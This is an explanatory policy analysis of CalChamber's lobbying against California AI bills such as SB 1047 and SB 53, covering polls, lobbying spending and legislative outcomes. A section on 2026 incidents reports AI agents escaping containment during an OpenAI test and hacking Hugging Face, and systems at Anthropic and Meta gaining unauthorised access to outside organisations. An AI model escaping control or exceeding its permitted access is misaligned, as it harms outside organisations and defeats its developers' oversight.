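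In September, AIPI wrote a poll jointly with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported 62% support and 25% opposition. This is the fairest of the polls because someone from each side agreed to the wording. However, the case against the bill in its main question was about open-source AI and the concentration of power, so the poll did not test CalChamber's best-known argument, that companies would leave. The poll also described "a new state board to regulate these AI models", which overstated the board's role in the final bill.

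| Poll (2024) | Respondents | Arguments against the bill in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | None | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Red tape, lost innovation, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision for CalChamber, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | New agency, fines for startups, companies leaving; no arguments in favour | 28% | 46% |
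| YouGov, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | None | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI and Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Concentration of power, harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

Support was about 50 percentage points higher in the most favourable polls than in CalChamber's. This suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were reacting to how the poll described the bill. In AIPI's July poll, 38% were unsure whether their legislators should vote for the bill. But both polls that gave arguments from each side found clear majorities in favour.

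AIPI's results also suggest that the idea of a new regulator did not turn CalChamber's respondents against the bill. In AIPI's *Poll* of 4 and 5 August, days before CalChamber's, 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to remove it.

CalChamber had better evidence that voters preferred federal rules. Respondents to its poll said by 51% to 25% that the federal level was best for AI safety policy, although they answered straight after reading the hostile description of SB 1047. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only federal regulation. The two results are compatible because a voter can prefer a national law and still want California to act if there isn't one.

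### "Imminent" threats and federal action

In its veto request of 6 September 2024, CalChamber told Newsom that the technology did not exist yet and that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". It also argued that the federal government was already acting, citing an executive order, company commitments and draft guidance, all of which were real.

Wiener had already answered similar objections in his letter to Lofgren. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with building weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models. He also argued that the public should not have to rely on unenforceable commitments, and that Congress had passed almost no major technology law in decades. After the veto, he told KQED, a public broadcaster, that the bill concerned harms "that people are trying to perpetrate today". In a California Senate press release on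 the day of the veto, Calvin warned that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly".

SB 1047 also conflicted less with federal policy than CalChamber suggested. It told developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it did not apply where federal law overrode it. The bill's opponents disagreed about that guidance. CalChamber cited it as proof that the federal government was acting, while Lofgren had objected that the standards did not yet exist. House Democrats made a version of the same objection. Lovely's *Lies and deception* reports that Sunny Gandhi of Encode called it "incorrect on two counts", saying that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require developers to follow it.

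Newsom did not fully accept the argument for waiting. In his veto message, quoted by Legal Dive, he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted — especially absent federal action by Congress", if it was based on evidence.

CalChamber had urged him not to let the "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" push California into hasty policy. The election did change federal policy. On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order. That May, the House narrowly passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). The Senate removed the ban, but in December Trump issued his order to challenge state AI laws. CalChamber was right that the federal government was acting on AI in September 2024, but much of that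 action depended on who was president.

CalChamber had also pointed out that California could still act the following year whatever the election result, and the state did so by passing SB 53. CalChamber's fear that rules would differ between states also has some support. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes separate laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois. Wiener's answer, according to Broadband Breakfast, is that SB 53 would make a good national standard.

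### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped containment during an internal test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. The public later learned that systems at Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote that once-hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns".

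These incidents weaken CalChamber's claim about imminence but do not fully refute it. The OpenAI incident came about 21 months after the veto request, and nobody has reported mass casualties or $500 million of damage from it. But laws take time to have an effect, and SB 1047's audits would have begun in January 2026, only months before the incident.

Pho (2026) asked supporters and opponents of SB 1047 about the incidents for *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Wiener said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI hack. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said, referring to people who had called him and his allies "doomers", not to CalChamber. Calvin, by then general counsel at Encode, claimed more broadly that the bill would have started work on mandatory audits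 and required companies to do more to prevent such incidents.

Wiener's claim is plausible. SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of several ways, including a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls. Both appear to fit what OpenAI disclosed, assuming the models were above the bill's thresholds. The duty to report had no exception for internal tests.

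Whether the incident counted would have depended on the word "demonstrably". OpenAI could have argued that breaking into one company did not raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Wiener could have answered that a system able to escape its developer's controls and attack an outside company plainly did. The Attorney General, and perhaps a court, would have had to decide. If the incident counted, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident had occurred. That date would have mattered because OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

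It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. Its ban on releasing dangerous models did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", which may describe the test in question. The duties that began before training would still have applied, and an auditor might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards but could also have missed them.

The bill would probably have made more difference to the investigation afterwards. OpenAI chose to let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident. The groups agreed to study only an 18-day period and not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Calvin praised their report but said that it hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. SB 1047 would have given an auditor a legal right to the unredacted documents needed to check compliance, and would have required the developer to publish a redacted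 report.

Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires companies to report only a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

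Lofgren and her fellow House Democrat Ro Khanna told Mission Local they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna said federal regulation was the better way and called for a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. CalChamber had made a similar argument in 2024, but two years later the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, said the criticism ignored his signing of SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

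## How much business lobbying has shaped California's AI laws

Critics of the business lobby argue that hard lobbying by companies and trade groups led politicians to weaken or block many of California's AI bills. The trade publication MLex wrote that the "deep-pocketed tech industry" had once again shown it could stop AI regulation, "even in California". There is good evidence that the lobbying was heavy and that bills were weakened. The evidence that the lobbying caused the weakening is patchier, and little of it is specific to CalChamber.

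### Lobbying money

CalChamber reported spending $5.4 million on lobbying state government in 2024, the sixth-largest total in California, according to *Lobbyists Spent More Than $500M in Sacramento Last Year*, an analysis by the news site CalMatters reprinted in San Jose Inside. That was about 1% of the $540 million that all organisations reported. CalMatters (2024) had ranked CalChamber tenth for 2023.

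KQED reported that CalChamber spent just under $1.2 million in the first quarter of 2024 lobbying on more than 100 bills and several state agencies. Split evenly among the bills, that is less than $12,000 each. Nobody outside CalChamber can tell how much of the money went to lobbying on AI because, as CalMatters (2025) explained, California does not require disclosure of which lobbyists worked on which bills.

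The table lists CalChamber separately from tech companies, their trade groups and venture capital. The 2025 figures come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

| Organisation | Type | Reported spending on state lobbying or advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| CalChamber | General business lobby | $5.4 million (2024) |
| Google | Tech company | $11.9 million (2024); more than $3.5 million (2025) |
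| Computer and Communications Industry Association | Tech trade group | $7.4 million, of which $7 million came from Google (2024) |
| Meta | Tech company | At least $4.6 million (2025) |
| a16z | Venture capital firm | $300,000 (2025) |
| Anthropic | AI developer | More than $200,000 (2025) |
| OpenAI | AI developer | Nearly $140,000 (2024); more than $155,000 (2025) |
| Service Employees International Union, state council | Union that supported SB 1047 | $3.4 million (2024) |
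| TechEquity | Nonprofit that favours AI regulation | Nearly $200,000 (2025) |

Google spent $10.7 million of its 2024 lobbying total between July and September, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). The Legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it in those months. But Google was also fighting a bill that would have made tech platforms pay news outlets, and its filings do not show how it divided the money. The trade association that received $7 million from Google also signed CalChamber's request that Newsom veto SB 1047, so CalChamber's coalition could spend more than CalChamber's own budget.

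Campaign spending has grown faster than spending on lobbying. CalMatters counted $39 million in political spending by AI and cryptocurrency companies in 2025, including campaign contributions and donations to nonprofits at politicians' request. Meta spent nearly $30 million of that, including $20 million on a committee supporting candidates who want fewer AI regulations. Catherine Bracy, TechEquity's founder, told CalMatters that a fund that large has "a chilling effect" even on legislators the company never targets. That effect is plausible but would be hard to detect in voting records. Meta also gave $1.2 million to nonprofits at the request of officials, including Newsom, whose spokesperson denied that such payments influence the governor's decisions.

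Opponents of regulation reply that AI safety groups are a well-funded lobby too, and these groups do lobby. Encode AI (2025) called itself "instrumental" in rallying opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws and said it had led five open letters about it. Anthropic supported SB 53 while paying for its own lobbying, and some AI company employees have donated to Wiener. Those donations do not show that their employers wanted his bills, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Google, which spent heavily in Sacramento while SB 1047 was before the governor, later gave $10,000 to a nonprofit at Wiener's request.

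Meta still reported spending more than 20 times as much on lobbying in 2025 as TechEquity reported spending on advocacy. Lobbying reports leave out the grants that pay for a nonprofit's research and publicity, so they understate the safety groups' resources. The reports also leave out Meta's $20 million committee.

Groups that spend more do not reliably win, either. By CalMatters' count, corporate lobbying got the desired result about 60% of the time in the 2023–24 session, while the service employees' union and the California Teachers Association got theirs nearly 70% of the time. That count ignores vetoes, so SB 1047, which passed the Legislature but was vetoed, counts as a success for the union that supported it and not for CalChamber.

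### CalChamber's record on AI bills

CalChamber opposed most of the bills below, and few became law in their original form. The 2026 positions and outcomes come from CalChamber's *2026 Cost Drivers* (2026). The last five rows are the AI bills CalChamber (2026) added to its cost-driver list in April.

| Bill | Subject | CalChamber's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic risks from the largest AI models | Opposed | Vetoed |
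| SB 53 (2025) | Safety disclosures by large AI developers | Oppose unless amended | Narrowed, then signed |
| SB 7 (2025) | Automated decisions about workers | Opposed | Vetoed |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Companion chatbots for children | Not on its 2025 lists of victories | Vetoed |
| AB 1018 (2025–26) | Automated decision systems | Opposed | Delayed in 2025, failed in 2026 |
| SB 947 (2026) | AI in firing and disciplining workers | Opposed, even after narrowing | Signed |
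| SB 951 (2026) | Notice of layoffs caused by AI | Opposed, even after narrowing | Signed |
| AB 1979 (2026) | AI in health care | Opposed, then neutral after amendments | Signed |
| AB 2575 (2026) | Disclosure and liability for AI in health care | Opposed | Vetoed |
| AB 2027 (2026) | Workplace technology | Opposed | Failed in committee |
| SB 1011 (2026) | Automated decision systems at utilities | Opposed | Stalled in the Senate |

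CalChamber may not have played a leading part in opposing AB 1064, a bill critics often cite. TechNet campaigned publicly against the bill, but CalChamber did not mention it in either of the two documents in which it advertised its successes that year.

In *2025 Major Victories* (2026), CalChamber claimed credit for its lobbying, telling members that all 29 of the year's bills it called cost drivers had failed or lost their objectionable provisions. CalChamber's *Advocacy in Action 2025* (2025) put the costs avoided at $2.5 billion for AB 1018 and $2.4 billion for SB 7. These claims support the critics' argument only weakly, because *Advocacy in Action* promotes a paid "advocacy membership", gives no method for its estimates, and counts AB 1018 as a saving although the bill's author had only postponed it.

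The 2026 list is more informative because it records what happened to each bill. Eleven of the bills on it concerned AI, automated decisions, pricing software or workplace technology. Five failed in the Legislature, Newsom vetoed one, and five became law after legislators amended them. Legislators removed all of SB 259's rules on online pricing and turned it into a bill about postal voting. They narrowed AB 1331 from a broad limit on workplace surveillance to one that covers only bathrooms.

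Legislators amended AB 1331, SB 947 and SB 951 on 21 August, and CalChamber removed all three from its cost-driver list in response. The amendments look like a negotiated package, though CalChamber's list does not record who negotiated it. CalChamber still opposed all three, and Newsom signed them.

### The narrowing of SB 53

SB 53 is the best-documented case of a bill being narrowed under pressure. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, and Encode's Nathan Calvin said it showed that Californians "do not need to choose between AI innovation and safety". In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) strengthened it, adding annual independent audits from 2030. Most of the changes over the next two months weakened it.

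| Subject | Earlier versions, July–August 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees with safety responsibilities |
| Assessments of risks from models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
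| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it harms people or property | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Casualties needed for a "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |

A model's "weights" are the numbers it learns in training. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, that anyone who steals them can run the model and strip out its safeguards. The rule on reporting a loss of control also changed. The July wording might have required a report when OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face in 2026, if the hack damaged the company's property. The final wording excluded any loss of control that only damaged property.

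Not every change was a concession, since the lower casualty figure made the law slightly broader. The $10 million maximum was also only weeks old; the 8 July text had left the amount blank.

CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association wrote a joint letter about the 5 September version, which already contained these changes. They thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but remained "oppose unless amended". They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to separate whistleblower rules for one industry and to making developers explain their redactions in published documents.

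They also asked for the law to cover more companies. They argued in the letter that SB 53 should apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue, since a small company could build a dangerous model. Newsom's expert group had made a similar argument, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The request was still surprising from a coalition that had warned in 2024 about the burden on startups. The Legislature had just raised the revenue threshold fivefold and did not change it in response.

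The case that lobbying shaped the law is strongest for this bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". Expert advice cannot explain why the bill lost its audits, because Newsom's expert group had recommended third-party assessment.

It is much less clear whose opposition mattered. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He named Anthropic, which gave technical help, and TechNet. When the Public Press asked who was behind individual edits, Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer". CalChamber had pressed in writing for changes since at least July, so it probably contributed, but so did companies with far more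 at stake.

The law suited some of those companies. Meta called it "a positive step" after Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

### Threats to leave and the governor's vetoes

In November 2025 the Los Angeles Times reported that tech companies had threatened to leave California unless its politicians dropped restrictive AI rules. Wong (2025) wrote in *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS*, "The tactic appeared to have worked, activists said." Critics often leave out "activists said" when they repeat this. It was the judgement of activists who had just lost, not the newspaper's own finding, although the headline was consistent with it. A later part of the same report, *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (Los Angeles Times, 2025), described a softer message, in which companies reminded policymakers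 that other states wanted their investment and jobs.

A threat to leave California can influence politicians even if no company would carry it out. A governor who sees a small chance of losing a large source of tax revenue may prefer to avoid the risk. The weak evidence that companies left therefore does not show that politicians ignored the threat.

The report's main example was AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), by Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". It criticized "Big Tech", not CalChamber. Newsom said he supported the bill's aim but feared its wording would stop minors from using AI tools at all. His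 reason overlaps with opponents' advertisements, which had warned that students would fall behind. The opponents may have persuaded him, or the bill may have been too broad.

His veto of SB 1047 is similarly ambiguous. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models might create "a false sense of security" and curtail innovation, much as CalChamber had told him. But he rejected its view that the threats were not urgent, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". A veto message is a public justification and may leave out a politician's real motives, but a governor simply following CalChamber's letter would have had no need to contradict it.

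People who were not business lobbyists also opposed the bill, including Pelosi, Lofgren and the academic Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom later chose to help lead his expert group. Their opposition gave him political cover that CalChamber could not have provided. Because of it, it is also impossible to say that he would have signed the bill if business groups had stayed silent.

CalChamber's own influence was probably greater on bills about how ordinary businesses use AI. The group exists to organise broad coalitions of employers. Few of its roughly 13,000 members train frontier models, but many use software to screen job applicants or set prices. In 2024, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a bill against discrimination by AI systems. KQED reported that nearly 100 companies opposed it, including the health insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating app Bumble and the drug company Pfizer.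 SB 1047 did not face such a wide range of corporate opponents. Bauer-Kahan's bill failed, and she tried again with AB 1018. Johnson reports in *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* that Bauer-Kahan postponed that bill in 2025 to allow more talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. It failed for good in 2026.

### Laws passed over business objections

California passed 42 AI laws in a decade, more than any other state, according to a Stanford count that KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* cited in December 2025. But the count doesn't distinguish weak laws from strong ones. CalMatters (2025) reviewed the 2025 session and found that strict bills tended to fail while milder ones on the same subject passed. A ban on harmful chatbot conversations with children failed, but a requirement for protocols on suicidal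 users became law. Six bills on algorithmic pricing were reduced to one. Advocates did win some outright victories, such as a browser setting that stops websites from passing on personal data.

Successful lobbying could explain why milder bills survived, but so could ordinary compromise or a cautious governor. The "No Robo Bosses" proposal helps a little to distinguish these explanations, because Newsom considered two versions of it. He vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025 and signed the second, SB 947, on 30 September 2026.

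CalChamber opposed both versions, so its opposition alone cannot explain the different outcomes. CalChamber acknowledged that SB 947 had become narrower, and the final version covered only discipline and dismissal. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) reports that employers may not rely solely on AI to fire or discipline someone, and that if they rely primarily on AI, a person must check the decision against other evidence, such as personnel files, and the worker must receive written notice. Business pressure may well have narrowed the law, but it did not prevent it.

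Newsom signed SB 951 the same day, requiring employers to add information about AI to the notices they already give before mass layoffs if AI caused the job losses. CalChamber opposed both bills because of compliance costs and penalties, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In an interview for Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new workplace laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy", though she thought much remained to be done.

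Politics had also changed by then. Newsom was near the end of his term and criticised Trump for failing to pass comprehensive AI regulation. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership." Earlier that month he had signed a law requiring chatbot operators to assess risks before release.

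Around 1 December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker announced a bill that would go further by setting "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* describes the aim as making sure safety keeps pace with innovation. The proposal conflicts with CalChamber's view that California should regulate only harmful uses of AI. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so if the bill passes, his successor will decide whether to sign it.
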